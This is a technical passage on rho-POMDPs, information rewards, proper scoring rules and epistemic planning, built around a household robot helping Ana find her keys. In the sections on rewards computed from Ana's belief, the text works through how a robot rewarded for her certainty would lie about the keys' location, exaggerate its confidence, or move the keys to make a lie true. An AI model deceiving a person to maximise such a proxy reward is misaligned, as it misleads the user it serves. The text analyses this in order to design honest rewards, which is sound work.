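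Their first planner, ρ-beliefUCT, calculates the exact belief at every node of the tree, which requires the full probability model and can be slow. The second, ρ-POMCP(β), carries a small bag of possible states along with each simulated one. It weights each state in the bag by how probable that state makes the simulated observation, adds the bag to those collected at the same node in earlier runs, and computes the reward from the whole collection. Thomas and colleagues prove that ρ-POMCP(β)'s estimates approach nearly optimal values if ρ is continuous. The museum reward isn't continuous, so this proof doesn't cover it, but ρ-beliefUCT only needs a bounded reward. In their experiments, both methods outperformed planners that look only one step ahead.

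Calculating the entropy takes only four terms for Ana's four places, but it becomes slow when a robot tracks continuous positions with a large set of weighted samples. Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2023), in *No Compromise in Solution Quality*, note that common estimates of entropy take time proportional to the square of the number of samples, and that the planner must calculate one at every node. Using small subsets of the samples is faster but can introduce a large bias. Their planner instead calculates quick-to-compute upper and lower bounds and tightens them only when they don't show which action is better, so it picks the same action as a planner that calculates the full estimate.

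### Committing to an answer

An ordinary POMDP can also reward knowledge. Matthijs Spaan and colleagues proposed the *POMDP with information rewards*, or POMDP-IR, in which the agent can state an answer at each step in addition to taking its usual action. The answer earns a reward that depends on whether it is right, but it doesn't change the world or produce an observation.

Suppose Ana earns 1 for naming the right place, loses 9 for naming a wrong one, and gets 0 for giving no answer. If she gives a place probability p, naming it earns her p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. At the start, naming the desk would earn her −5 on average, so she gives no answer. After finding the desk, the coat and the shelf empty, she names the drawer and earns 1 without having seen the keys. To produce the threshold of 0.95 in her specification, the penalty for a wrong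 answer would have to be 19.

The reward depends only on the state and the action, yet Ana's expected reward from her best answer depends on how certain she is:

ρ(b) = max(0, 10 · b(desk) − 9, 10 · b(coat) − 9, 10 · b(shelf) − 9, 10 · b(drawer) − 9)

This function is convex and piecewise linear, with one linear piece for each answer and one for giving no answer. It starts to rise at the threshold, instead of jumping there as the museum reward does.

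Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, prove that this works in general. They convert a ρ-POMDP with a piecewise-linear convex reward into a POMDP-IR by creating, for each vector α, an answer that earns α(s) in state s. They convert a POMDP-IR into a ρ-POMDP by turning each answer's rewards into a vector. If the agent always gives the answer with the highest expected reward, corresponding policies have the same value in both models. Results about one model, such as the error bound for tangents, therefore apply to the other.

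The additional answers also slow planning only slightly. Ana can open one of four places or wait, and she can name one of four places or none, which makes 25 combinations. But her answer doesn't affect what happens next, so a planner can choose the best answer and the best physical action separately and compare only ten options.

Satsangi and colleagues give an example with two states in which the reward is negative entropy. They draw tangents at the beliefs that give the first state probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The resulting POMDP-IR has two answers, and each earns −0.35 if it is right and −1.21 if it is wrong. Up to rounding, these are the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3. Choosing an answer therefore amounts to assigning probability 0.7 to one state and 0.3 to the other, then receiving the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true state.

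The *logarithmic score* is a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades a probability distribution against what turns out to be true. If an agent announces the distribution c and x turns out to be true, its score is log c(x). An agent with belief b therefore expects a score of Σ_x b(x) · log c(x). As a function of b, this expected score is the tangent plane to negative entropy at c. Negative entropy is convex, so its tangent planes never lie above it, and the agent maximizes its expected score by announcing its own belief. That maximum is Σ_x b(x) · log b(x), which is −H(b). Yotam and Indelman (2023) also write negative entropy as an agent's expected log-belief, averaged with that same belief, in *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees*.

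### What a bit of information is worth

Opening things takes Ana effort, so her reward has to weigh information against that effort. Lauri and colleagues subtract an uncertainty measure from an ordinary reward and let the user choose the measure's weight. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that the weight can be derived from theory. They draw on *active inference*, which describes perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. In this framework, an agent chooses actions that minimise its *expected free energy*, which has one part for reaching preferred outcomes and another for gaining information.

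They study tasks in which an agent makes observations at a known price c and then commits to a final action. The expected free energy G of an observation is

G = c − I(b) + the average, over possible results, of the lowest G available next

where I(b) is the expected information gain. If the agent commits, G is minus its expected reward. Reversing all the signs turns this into the Bellman equation of a ρ-POMDP in which observing earns I(b) − c. Minimising expected free energy therefore gives the same policy as solving that ρ-POMDP, without discounting and over a fixed number of steps. The weight on information is 1, with information in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). The proof assumes that the hidden state never changes, and an extension to agents that also move around still requires that gathering information leave it alone. A visitor who moved Ana's keys would break this assumption.

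The fixed weight performed well in some tests. On one grid task, the agent succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for the planner that Cooper and Velasquez compared it with. But the weight that earned the most reward was 0.5 in three of the five environments for which they list it, and they acknowledge that the agent explored too much in one of those three.

A weight of 1 also has no fixed meaning if the other rewards are in arbitrary units. Opening the desk reduces Ana's uncertainty by 0.97 bits on average, or 0.67 nats. If each opening subtracts 1 point, neither this opening nor any later one is worth it, so she never starts searching. If the modeller had recorded the same effort as 0.5 points, she would open the desk. In the tests, the final action also earned a reward that depended on the hidden state. Ana gets no such reward, so she would have to say how much effort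 her knowledge is worth.

### When the belief is Ana's

The convexity theorem, the convergence proofs, the equivalence with POMDP-IR and the result on expected free energy all assume that the reward depends on the acting agent's own belief. If the robot were rewarded this way, it would have no reason to tell Ana where the keys are, because it can see them and the entropy of its belief about their location is zero from the start.

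Satsangi and colleagues say explicitly that their models leave out the person who uses the information. In their surveillance example, a robot may detect suspicious activity, but human users outside the model decide how to react. This works as long as the users learn whatever the robot learns, but Ana doesn't have the robot's information.

The obvious remedy is to keep the entropy reward but compute it from Ana's belief. Suppose again that she thinks the robot names the right place 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong places at random. How to obtain this figure, and what happens if it is wrong, are questions about the observation model. The keys are in the drawer, and the table shows what Ana would believe after each sentence. Its last column gives the logarithmic score for the true place, log₂ b(drawer).

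| What the robot says | Her likeliest place | Her probability for the drawer | Entropy of her belief, in bits | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Desk, 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.85 | −3.32 |
| "In the drawer" | Drawer, 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.19 | −0.42 |
| "On the shelf" | Shelf, 0.871 | 0.016 | 0.74 | −5.95 |
| "In the coat" | Coat, 0.920 | 0.011 | 0.51 | −6.46 |
| "In the desk" | Desk, 0.947 | 0.009 | 0.37 | −6.83 |

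The truth leaves Ana's beliefs with more entropy than any of the three lies. A robot rewarded for reducing that entropy would tell her that the keys are in the desk, because she already thinks this is the most likely place and hearing it would make her almost certain. The truth, that they are in the drawer, would leave her less sure because it contradicts what she expected. She couldn't correct the robot by rating how sure its answer made her, because the lie would get the highest rating.

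The logarithmic score ranks the sentences differently. The truth raises it from −3.32 to −0.42, and every lie makes it worse than silence.

Negative entropy is an agent's expected logarithmic score under its own belief. After the lie, Ana's entropy is 0.37 bits, so she expects a score of −0.37. Her actual score is −6.83, because the keys are in the drawer. The robot knows where the keys are, so it should calculate the score from what it knows, not from what she believes.

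When Ana searches alone, the two calculations agree on average. She can choose where to look but not what she will find, and the Bellman equation weights each result by the probability she gives it. The calculations would also agree on average for the robot's sentences if it named the right place nine times out of ten. Before hearing a sentence, Ana would expect it to reduce her entropy from 1.85 to 0.59 bits, and her expected logarithmic score would be −0.59. But a robot rewarded for her certainty can choose to say "in the desk" every time. The sentences then don't have the probabilities she assumes, so her certainty no longer indicates her accuracy.

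The reward for committing to an answer changes in the same way. Satsangi and colleagues' theorem allows the modeller to score the actual answers or use ρ(b) directly when the belief is the agent's own, but these rewards differ when the belief is Ana's. After the lie, she assigns the desk a probability of 0.947, so ρ(b) is 10 · 0.947 − 9 = 0.47, while after the truth it is 0. If her actual answer is scored instead, the lie leads her to name the desk and lose 9. After the truth she is only 75 per cent sure, so she gives no answer and loses nothing. The modeller should therefore let Ana choose her answer by her own belief and score it against the real location of the keys.

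Even then, an answer shows only whether she has passed the threshold. If a wrong answer loses 19, she needs a probability above 0.95 to name a place. The lie leaves her just short of that, so she earns nothing whether the robot lies or tells the truth, and the robot has no reason to prefer the truth. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because it changes with every change in her probability for the true place.

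### Getting Ana past the threshold

A true sentence leaves Ana at 0.75, short of the 0.95 she asked for, so the robot can add the photograph. Suppose she trusts it as much as the sentence and thinks that errors in the two are independent. Her probability becomes

0.75 · 0.9 / (0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1/3) = 0.988

This passes both thresholds. If she has to name a place, she now names the drawer and earns 1. Her entropy is 0.11 bits and her logarithmic score is −0.02.

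The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the robot repeats its sentence, Ana learns nothing new, and if a faulty camera produced both the sentence and the picture, the picture adds little. More evidence doesn't fix the entropy reward, because a false photograph of the keys in the desk would support the lie and reduce her entropy to 0.02 bits, which is lower than the truth and a genuine photograph achieve together.

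### Choosing a score

If the robot knows where the keys are, simpler scores also rank the truth first. For instance, the modeller could reward it with Ana's probability for the true place. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* uses a similar formula for a person who teaches a robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), the person knows which of eight reward functions is the right one, and the robot starts by giving each the same probability. At each step, the person earns the ordinary reward plus

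κ · (the robot's new probability for the true reward function − its old one)

where κ sets how much teaching counts. Applied to Ana with κ = 1, this gives the robot 0.65 for the truth and −0.09 for saying that the keys are in the desk.

The choice of score matters more when the helper is unsure. Suppose the robot only glimpsed the keys in poor light and assigns probability 0.7 to the drawer and 0.3 to the shelf. It could tell Ana these probabilities, or exaggerate its confidence so that she assigns 0.99 to the drawer and 0.01 to the shelf. If its reward is the probability she assigns to the true place, exaggerating gives a higher expected reward (0.7 · 0.99 + 0.3 · 0.01 = 0.70) than being frank (0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58). With the logarithmic score, being frank gives the higher expected reward, −0.88 compared with −2.00.

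This holds for any belief q that the robot might have, because its expected logarithmic score for Ana's belief b splits into two parts:

Σ_x q(x) · log₂ b(x) = −H(q) − D(q, b)

The first part depends only on the robot's own uncertainty. The second, D(q, b), is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if Ana's belief equals the robot's and positive otherwise. The robot therefore does best by giving Ana its own probabilities. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if reporting one's real belief always maximises the expected score. The logarithmic score is *strictly proper*, meaning that no other report does equally well.

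The logarithmic score is minus infinity if Ana gives the true place a probability of zero. If she had ruled out the shelf and a visitor then moved the keys there, no amount of other rewards could outweigh the loss. The *Brier score*, another strictly proper rule, avoids this problem. It adds up the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for the right place and 0 for the others. With a minus sign to make it a reward, it can't fall below −2. This reward is −1.10 if the robot says nothing, −0.08 if it tells the truth and −1.88 if it says "in the desk".

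Neither score stops the robot from moving the keys. If it says "in the desk" and then puts them there, Ana assigns a probability of 0.947 to their actual location. Her logarithmic score is then −0.08, higher than the −0.42 for truthfully saying "in the drawer", so the specification still needs its ban on moving the keys.

The robot should also receive the score at each step until the sister arrives. If it received the score only once, right after speaking, it would have no reason to tell Ana that a visitor had moved the keys.

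### Planning for someone else's belief

Other work has given robots a reason to affect what people believe, or to plan what to tell them. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) considers people who are unsure of a robot's goals and infer them from its movements. The robot's objective includes an explicit incentive to communicate. The paper also describes an effort to make communication follow from the robot's ordinary reward, by modelling how its actions change people's beliefs and how those beliefs change what people do. Ana's robot would still need the explicit incentive, because she doesn't act on what she learns.

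*A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (Renoux, Veiga and colleagues, 2020) extends POMDP-IR so that an agent working with people can plan its communication as well as its search for information. A household robot that can't see the keys at first needs to plan both, since it has to decide where to look and when it knows enough to speak.

In one respect, a reward on Ana's belief is easier to plan with than a reward on the robot's own. Once her belief is part of the state, her logarithmic score is an ordinary state-based reward. The robot averages it over the states it considers possible, as in any POMDP, so the value function is again piecewise linear. This also works for rewards that are not convex in her belief, such as a reward of 1 when she assigns the true place a probability of at least 0.95, or a penalty if a visitor's probabilities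 change.

The main difficulty is the number of states, because Ana's belief can in principle be any distribution over the four places. But in a short task it can take only a limited number of values. If the robot can say one of four sentences or nothing, and then show one of four photographs or none, there are at most 25 combinations, each leading to one belief. Every further event multiplies that number, and so does uncertainty about how far Ana trusts the robot or whether she heard it.

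## Planning with formulas about knowledge

A reward computed from Ana's belief requires a probability for every place, and the number of possible beliefs multiplies with every event. *Epistemic planning* usually leaves out the probabilities and records only which situations each agent considers possible. This lets it handle several agents at once, including what they know about each other's knowledge. The planner searches for actions that make true a formula such as ∃x K_Ana in(x), which means "there is a place where Ana knows the keys to be".

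Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, based a planner on *dynamic epistemic logic*, which describes how events change what agents know. They kept the outline of classical planning but replaced its states with models of what agents know and its actions with models of what agents notice.

### States, events and updates

An *epistemic state* contains a set of *worlds*, each with a list of the facts that hold in it. One of these worlds is the actual one. For each agent, links connect the worlds that the agent can't tell apart, and every world is linked to itself. An agent knows whatever is true in every world that the agent's links connect to the actual one.

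Ana's task starts with four worlds, one for each place the keys might be, and the drawer world is the actual one. Ana's links connect all four, so she doesn't know where the keys are, and the goal formula is false. The robot can see the keys, so its links connect each world only to itself. This means the robot knows where the keys are in whichever of the four worlds is actual, so Ana knows that it knows. A list of the places she hasn't ruled out couldn't express what she knows about the robot's knowledge.

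An *event model* describes an action as a set of events that may be taking place, with links between events that an agent can't tell apart. Each event has a *precondition*, which must be true for it to happen, and a *postcondition*, which lists the facts it changes. If the robot truthfully says "in the drawer" and everyone hears and believes it, the model needs only one event. That event has the precondition in(drawer) and changes no facts.

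The *product update*, written ⊗, combines a state with an action:

- The new worlds are all pairs (w, e) of an old world w and an event e such that w satisfies the precondition of e.
- An agent can't tell (w, e) from (w′, e′) if she could tell neither w from w′ nor e from e′.
- The facts in (w, e) are those of w, except where the postcondition of e changes them.
- The new actual world pairs the old actual world with the event that really happens.

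The robot's sentence is paired with each of the four worlds, and only the drawer world satisfies its precondition, so the other three are removed. Ana's only remaining link leads from the drawer world to itself, which makes K_Ana in(drawer) true, and therefore also the goal, ∃x K_Ana in(x). If the robot waits instead, the precondition is always true, so all four worlds remain with their links and the goal is still false. The two resulting epistemic states differ even though the keys are in the drawer in both cases.

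Bolander makes the same point with the father who has to fetch a present from one of two post offices. If the present is at the second one, and he tries the first and goes home again, nothing has physically changed, but he now knows where the present is.

### The planning task

An epistemic planning task consists of three things, (A, s₀, φ_g), where A is a finite set of epistemic actions, s₀ is the initial epistemic state, and φ_g is the goal formula. A solution is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_n such that each action is applicable when its turn comes and

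s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ a_n ⊨ φ_g,

where ⊨ means that the formula is true in the state on the left.

For Ana, A can contain waiting and four truthful announcements, one per place. The only applicable announcement is "in the drawer", and it solves the task in one step. The robot can't say "in the desk" in this model, because the precondition in(desk) is false in the actual world. The modeller has left false announcements out of A, so this doesn't show that a real robot would be honest. The modeller can also enforce the ban on moving the keys by leaving out every action that would move them.

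Planning is harder if the robot hasn't seen the keys. It must then treat all four worlds as possibly actual, and a formula counts as true only if it is true in all of them. No single announcement is applicable, because the keys could be somewhere other than the announced place. But the robot can look for the keys and then tell Ana what it found.

Looking has four events, one per place, each with the precondition that the keys are in that place. Only the robot can distinguish these events, because Ana sees it looking but not what it finds. Telling also has four events, with the preconditions K_robot in(desk), K_robot in(coat) and so on, and both agents can distinguish them.

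| Stage of the plan | Worlds | Which worlds the robot can't tell apart | Which worlds Ana can't tell apart | Does Ana know where the keys are? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | All four | All four | No |
| After looking | 4 | None | All four | No |
| After telling | 4 | None | None | Yes, in each world |

Four worlds remain at the end because the robot is still planning and doesn't know where it will find the keys. Bolander calls this *plan-time* uncertainty, because it will be gone once the robot carries out the plan. Ana's uncertainty at the start is *run-time* uncertainty, which remains during the plan until an event removes it. The goal ∃x K_Ana in(x) is true in all four final worlds, so looking and then telling solves the task. If the modeller had written K_Ana in(drawer) instead, the goal would be true in only one of them, and the planner would find no solution.

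### Keeping the location from the flatmate

Suppose Ana shares the house with a flatmate and doesn't want him to know where the keys are. The goal becomes

∃x K_Ana in(x) ∧ ¬∃x K_flatmate in(x),

where ∧ means "and". At the start he can't tell the four worlds apart either, so only the second half is true. If the robot says "in the drawer" aloud, one world remains for both of them. Ana now knows where the keys are, but so does he, and the goal is still false.

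The robot could instead send the sentence to Ana's phone without her flatmate suspecting anything. This action has two events, "message", with the precondition in(drawer), and "nothing", which is always possible. The message is sent, and Ana and the robot know it, but her flatmate believes that nothing is happening. Links must have a direction to represent his mistake, so his arrow leads from "message" to "nothing" and not back.

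The message can be paired only with the drawer world, but "nothing" can be paired with all four, so the product update gives five worlds. In the actual world, the keys are in the drawer and Ana has received the message. Her only arrow from this world leads back to it, so she knows where the keys are. Her flatmate's arrows from it lead to the four worlds in which nothing happened. The keys are in a different place in each, so he doesn't know where they are, and the goal is true.

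In those four worlds Ana hasn't learned anything, so he also believes, falsely, that she doesn't know where the keys are. His arrows no longer lead to the actual world, so they describe belief rather than knowledge. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) explains the usual distinction. S5, the logic of knowledge, requires that whatever an agent knows is true, whereas KD45, the logic of belief, requires only that the agent's beliefs be consistent.

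The robot could also whisper to Ana while her flatmate watches. If he realises that the robot is telling her where the keys are but can't hear which place it names, he can't tell the four possible sentences apart, though she can.

| What the robot does | Worlds | Ana knows where the keys are | Flatmate knows where they are | What he believes about her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | No | No | She doesn't know (true) |
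| Says it aloud | 1 | Yes | Yes | She knows (true) |
| Whispers it while he watches | 4 | Yes | No | She knows (true) |
| Sends a message he doesn't suspect | 5 | Yes | No | She doesn't know (false) |

Both the whisper and the message achieve the goal, but the message has the epistemic side effect of making his belief that Ana is ignorant false. If Ana minds this, the modeller can require that he not believe she is ignorant, and the planner will choose the whisper. If she wants to hide that she knows, the modeller can require that he believe she is ignorant, and the planner will choose the message.

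Event models can also represent changes that someone doesn't see. Bolander and Andersen use the Sally-Ann test from psychology, in which Sally leaves the room and Ann moves a marble from a basket to a box. In their version, everyone knows that Ann might move the marble, so Sally doesn't know where it is when she returns. Similarly, if Ana knows that visitors sometimes move her keys, she will be unsure where they are after she leaves the room. If the possibility doesn't occur to her, the modeller should use one-way arrows, as with the flatmate. Ana will then still be sure that the keys are where she left them, even if a visitor has moved them.

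### A surprise for the daughter

Bolander's birthday example also contains a secret. The father wants the present at home and wrapped, and he doesn't want his daughter to know that he has it:

At(Father, Home) ∧ Has(Father, Present) ∧ Wrapped(Present) ∧ ¬K_Daughter Has(Father, Present)

Without the last part, he could wrap the present at the post office or at home. Bolander models wrapping as an action that only people in the same place notice, while everyone else believes nothing has happened. If his daughter is at home, she would see him wrap the present there and know that he had it, so the planner has him wrap it before he goes home.

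This plan depends on an accurate model of what she notices. In the example, she learns about the present by seeing her father wrap it. A real child might also draw conclusions from seeing him carry a wrapped parcel, and the modeller would have to add an event for that.

The father can also phone a post office employee and ask whether the present is there. Her sincere answer can be "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and each is an event with a precondition about what she knows. She may also volunteer the information if he has told her that he wants the present and she has adopted this as her own goal. She can then work out that he can't fetch it without knowing where it is, so her plan will include telling him. His knowledge is only a means to getting the present, as Ana's is when she wants the keys in her hand.

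### When no method can decide whether a plan exists

For a single agent, a computer can always determine whether an epistemic planning task has a solution. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, and the agent's knowledge depends only on which of these she can't tell apart. Once the planner merges duplicate worlds, there are finitely many states. A search that tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans and so on will either reach the goal or run out of new states.

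With two or more agents, there can be infinitely many epistemic states, even if there is only one fact to know. Ana may not know whether her flatmate knows whether she knows where the keys are, and such chains can be of any length. Bolander and Andersen conclude that the problem is only *semi-decidable* in this case. If there is a plan, the search will eventually find it, but if there is none, the search may go on forever.

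An infinite number of states doesn't by itself rule out a method that always determines whether a plan exists. A standard way to rule one out is to show that epistemic actions can imitate a computer. A chain of linked worlds serves as the computer's memory, each action carries out one instruction, and the goal formula is true when the program halts. A method that always determined whether a plan exists could then also determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Bolander reports that the problem is undecidable even for two agents and actions that change no physical facts. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) gives a new proof of undecidability.

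This means that no solver can accept every epistemic planning task and always report correctly when there is no plan. Ana's task is still not hard, since its solution has one step. Researchers have looked for restrictions that make the general problem decidable. The table combines results from Bolander and from Burigana's (2025) tutorial in *Epistemic Planning*.

| Restriction | Deciding whether a plan exists |
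|---|---|
| None, with two or more agents | Undecidable |
| One agent | Decidable |
| Preconditions mention only physical facts | Decidable, in at most (n + 1)-fold exponential time if the goal nests knowledge n levels deep |
| As above, and no action changes a physical fact | PSPACE-complete |
| As above, with only certain kinds of action, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |
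| All agents see every physical action and know when others observe or hear something | PSPACE-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder, but a computer can solve them with moderate memory. Classical planning is also PSPACE-complete. "(n + 1)-fold exponential" means a tower of n + 1 exponents, so for Ana's goal, where n is 1, the bound is doubly exponential.

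Which row Ana's task falls into depends on how the modeller writes it. If the robot only makes announcements, with preconditions such as in(drawer), the task is in the NP-complete row. If the robot also has to cross the room, an action changes a physical fact, and only the weaker result for physical preconditions applies. Neither result covers a task in which the robot tells Ana whatever it has found, because that action has a precondition about the robot's knowledge.

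### Translating the task for a classical planner

One practical approach is to translate statements about knowledge into ordinary facts and use a classical planner. Christian Muise and others developed such a translation. As Burigana describes it, a state is a set of *restricted modal literals*, which are facts preceded by any sequence of "not" and "agent i believes", such as "the flatmate believes that Ana does not believe that the keys are in the drawer".

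A limit on nesting keeps the set of belief statements finite. With four places and three agents (Ana, her flatmate and the robot), there are 24 belief statements of depth one, if statements about the absence of a belief don't count separately. Each further level multiplies the number by six, giving 144 of depth two and 864 of depth three. Burigana reports that Muise's planner outperformed the dedicated solver EFP 2.0 on smaller problems but did worse on those that needed deeper nesting.

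The restricted statements also leave out "or", so the planner can represent that Ana believes the keys are in the drawer, but not that she believes they are on the shelf or in the drawer. If she finds the desk, the coat and the shelf empty, the modeller has to state that she now believes the keys are in the drawer. *E-PDDL* (2021), an earlier proposal for a shared input language, notes a related limitation of PDKB-PDDL, a language for such translations, which requires every action to list all its effects.

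A translation by Kominis and Geffner covers the last row of the table above, where agents always know when someone else observes or hears something. It could handle the whisper, but not the message the flatmate doesn't suspect. Muise's translation allows private actions. Cooper and colleagues instead use the statement "Ana sees whether the keys are in the drawer" as a basic fact. If that statement is true and the keys are in the drawer, then Ana knows they are there. Their version also covers *common knowledge*, which means that all agents know something, all agents know that they all know it, and so on without end.

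### Planning with perspectives

Another approach computes what an agent believes from what she has seen, without storing her beliefs in the state. The planner keeps a sequence of ordinary world states, and a function computes each agent's perspective on that sequence. To check whether Ana's flatmate knows what she believes, the planner first works out what he has seen of the world and of her, and then what she has seen according to him.

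In *Beyond Static Assumptions*, Hu, Li and Xu (2026) change how such a planner treats facts that an agent can no longer see. Previous models assumed that these facts stay the same unless the agent observes otherwise. If Ana saw the keys in the desk on Monday, she would still believe they were there on Wednesday. In the new model, agents use their earlier observations to predict changes. If Ana also saw the keys in the coat on Tuesday, and knows that someone moves them one place each evening, from desk to coat to shelf, she can expect them on the shelf on Wednesday. Hu and colleagues prove that beliefs computed this way satisfy the KD45 axioms, and test the planner on Grapevine, a benchmark in which agents share secrets.

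These beliefs concern the values of variables, so they suit a goal written with Kv, the operator for knowing a value. A first-order planning language similarly reduces the number of actions a modeller has to write. A single action tell(x) can let x stand for any place, as Bolander does for moving between locations. One such action would also be enough for telling someone the four-digit code of a safe, but a planner that stores every world would still have to start with 10,000 worlds, one for each possible code.

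### Dedicated solvers

The Epistemic Forward Planner (EFP) works with full epistemic states. Its input language is based on mA*, which *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) calls the most widely accepted comprehensive language for describing actions in epistemic planning. The main difficulty is that product updates can make the states grow exponentially.

Solvers limit this growth by merging worlds that no formula can distinguish, a step called *bisimulation contraction*. Suppose the robot sends Ana the same message twice. After the second message, the product update gives seven worlds. Two can't be reached from the actual world by following anyone's arrows, and the other five have the same structure as before the repeat. A solver that contracts the state can detect that the second message changed nothing and stop exploring that plan.

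A newer solver also limits how deeply the planning agent reasons about other agents' knowledge. It starts with the depth of the goal formula and raises the limit if it finds no plan. Ana's basic goal has depth one, but the plan of looking and then telling needs a limit of two, one for the precondition that the robot knows where the keys are and one for the goal. Burigana, one of the solver's developers, reports that it ran out of time on 44 test problems, compared with 104 for a breadth-first search without such a limit. On the six problem families where he compared it with EFP 2.0, it ran out of time on 31 problems, compared with 125 for EFP 2.0.

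Recognising repeated states proved essential. An earlier version of the depth-limited solver reduced each state to the smallest possible size but could produce different results for equivalent states. It ran out of time on 170 problems, so it did worse than the search without a limit. Other groups try to guide the search towards promising states. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* does this with graph neural networks.

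### A common input language

These solvers are hard to compare because they accept different kinds of problems and often have their own input languages. Participants at a 2017 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, hoped for a competition and an epistemic extension of PDDL, the standard language of classical planning. *E-PDDL* proposed a shared language in 2021.

Burigana and Fabiano's EPDDL, published in 2026, covers the whole of dynamic epistemic logic. Its *action type libraries* define kinds of actions, such as a public announcement or a private change to the world, separately from any problem that uses them. For Ana's task, a modeller could define a private announcement once and use it for all four places. A library also shows which part of the logic a solver must support.

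Burigana and Fabiano also organise the International Epistemic Planning Competition, which was set up to use this language. They scheduled the first edition for the ICAPS 2026 planning conference in Dublin, from 26 June to 2 July. The number of correct solutions matters most, followed by the range of problems a solver can handle, and then its use of time and memory. Teams don't see the competition problems beforehand, and a program checks every plan. Solvers that don't use dynamic epistemic logic can take part by translating the problems, so the competition can compare all three approaches.

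### What formulas can express and what they leave out

Goals that involve secrets or nested knowledge are clearly easier to write as formulas than as rewards on beliefs. For example, a modeller can write "Ana knows where the keys are, her flatmate doesn't, and he doesn't know that she knows" as a one-line formula. With probabilities, the modeller would need the flatmate's distribution over Ana's possible distributions, and thresholds for what counts as knowing.

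However, the logic cannot represent degrees of confidence. If Ana thinks the robot is right nine times out of ten, hearing "in the drawer" leaves her 75 per cent sure that the keys are there. The modeller can only treat the robot as infallible, which removes three worlds and makes her certain, or as fallible, which removes none and means she has learned nothing about where the keys are.

Unreliable hearing causes a similar problem. If the kitchen tap is running, Ana may or may not hear the robot's sentence, so saying it has two possible events. A *strong* plan must succeed whatever happens, so the robot would have to turn off the tap first. A *weak* plan only needs to be able to succeed, so saying the sentence once is enough. Neither standard distinguishes a sentence that Ana misses one time in ten from one that she misses nine times in ten.

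False beliefs can also break the model. Suppose the robot has sent Ana the secret message, so her flatmate believes she doesn't know where the keys are. She then says aloud, "I know where they are." Only the actual world satisfies the precondition of this announcement, so the other four disappear. His arrows led only to those four, so he now considers no world possible. In the model, a person believes a statement if it is false in none of the worlds he considers possible, so he counts as believing everything, even that the keys are in the desk and that they aren't. By the goal formula, he now "knows" where they are, and the robot has apparently failed to keep the secret.

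A real flatmate would conclude that he had missed something. Modelling this requires a rule for revising false beliefs, which the product update alone does not provide. The modeller also writes every event model by hand, so if Ana often ignores messages, the planner won't learn this from experience.

### Belief bases in a POMDP

*A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) combines formulas about belief with learning from experience. Each agent has a *belief base*, a set of sentences it explicitly believes. Its *implicit* beliefs are everything that follows from these sentences together with some background knowledge.

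After Ana searches three places, her base might contain "not in the desk", "not in the coat" and "not on the shelf". The background knowledge is that the keys are in exactly one of the four places, so she implicitly believes they are in the drawer. An ordinary logic solver can check this, so the modeller doesn't have to list the conclusion as an effect.

In a *belief-base POMDP*, the state contains the physical facts and the agents' explicit beliefs. The learning agent observes its own belief base. For every action, the modeller writes formulas that determine which facts and beliefs will hold afterwards. Rewards also use formulas, one for the state before an action and one for the state after it. Let G be the formula "the keys are in some place x, and Ana implicitly believes that they are in x". The robot could receive a reward of 1 whenever G changes from false to true and −1 whenever it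 changes back.

Engesser and colleagues tested the method on a simple version of Wumpus World, a standard puzzle in artificial intelligence. An agent has to cross a seven-by-seven grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, and it dies if it enters a cell containing one of two monsters, called wumpuses. The agent can't see the wumpuses, but it can smell a wumpus from any adjacent cell, and from the smells it can infer that some cells are safe. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for dying. The two wumpuses can be arranged in 1,081 ways, so each arrangement comes up only about once in 1,081 training episodes.

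The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each situation, and took the agent's belief base as the situation. They compared this basic version with two additions. The first was a reward of 0.01 whenever the agent discovered a new smelly cell. The second was a *shield*, which allowed the agent to enter a cell only if it could infer that the cell contained no wumpus. They trained each version ten times and tested it at regular intervals on 100 starting arrangements.

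With the shield, the agent never ran into a wumpus, but it needed more steps to reach the goal. The shield alone gave the best overall result, measured as success rate minus death rate. The reward for smells also helped, but less. Combining the two took slightly fewer steps than the shield alone but gave a slightly worse overall result.

The experiment shows that logical inference can make learning safer when an agent acts on its own beliefs. It is weaker evidence about a robot that is supposed to inform someone. The agent's goal was to cross the grid, and even the reward for discovering smells was meant to help it do so. The actions had fixed outcomes, and the belief bases contained no probabilities. Engesser and colleagues allow the reward to depend on other agents' beliefs, but they leave such cases to future work. One example is an assistant that learns which information will persuade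 a person to cycle to work. For Ana's robot, the relevant belief base would be Ana's, and the modeller would still have to write the formulas that determine how the robot's sentences change it.

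## Modelling how the person's beliefs change

Every explicit representation of Ana's beliefs needs an observation model. The robot sees where she walks and what she opens, but it has to infer the rest from assumptions about five things.

| Part of the model | Question about Ana | What can happen if the modeller leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sight and hearing | Can she hear the robot over the tap? | The robot counts a sentence that never reached her |
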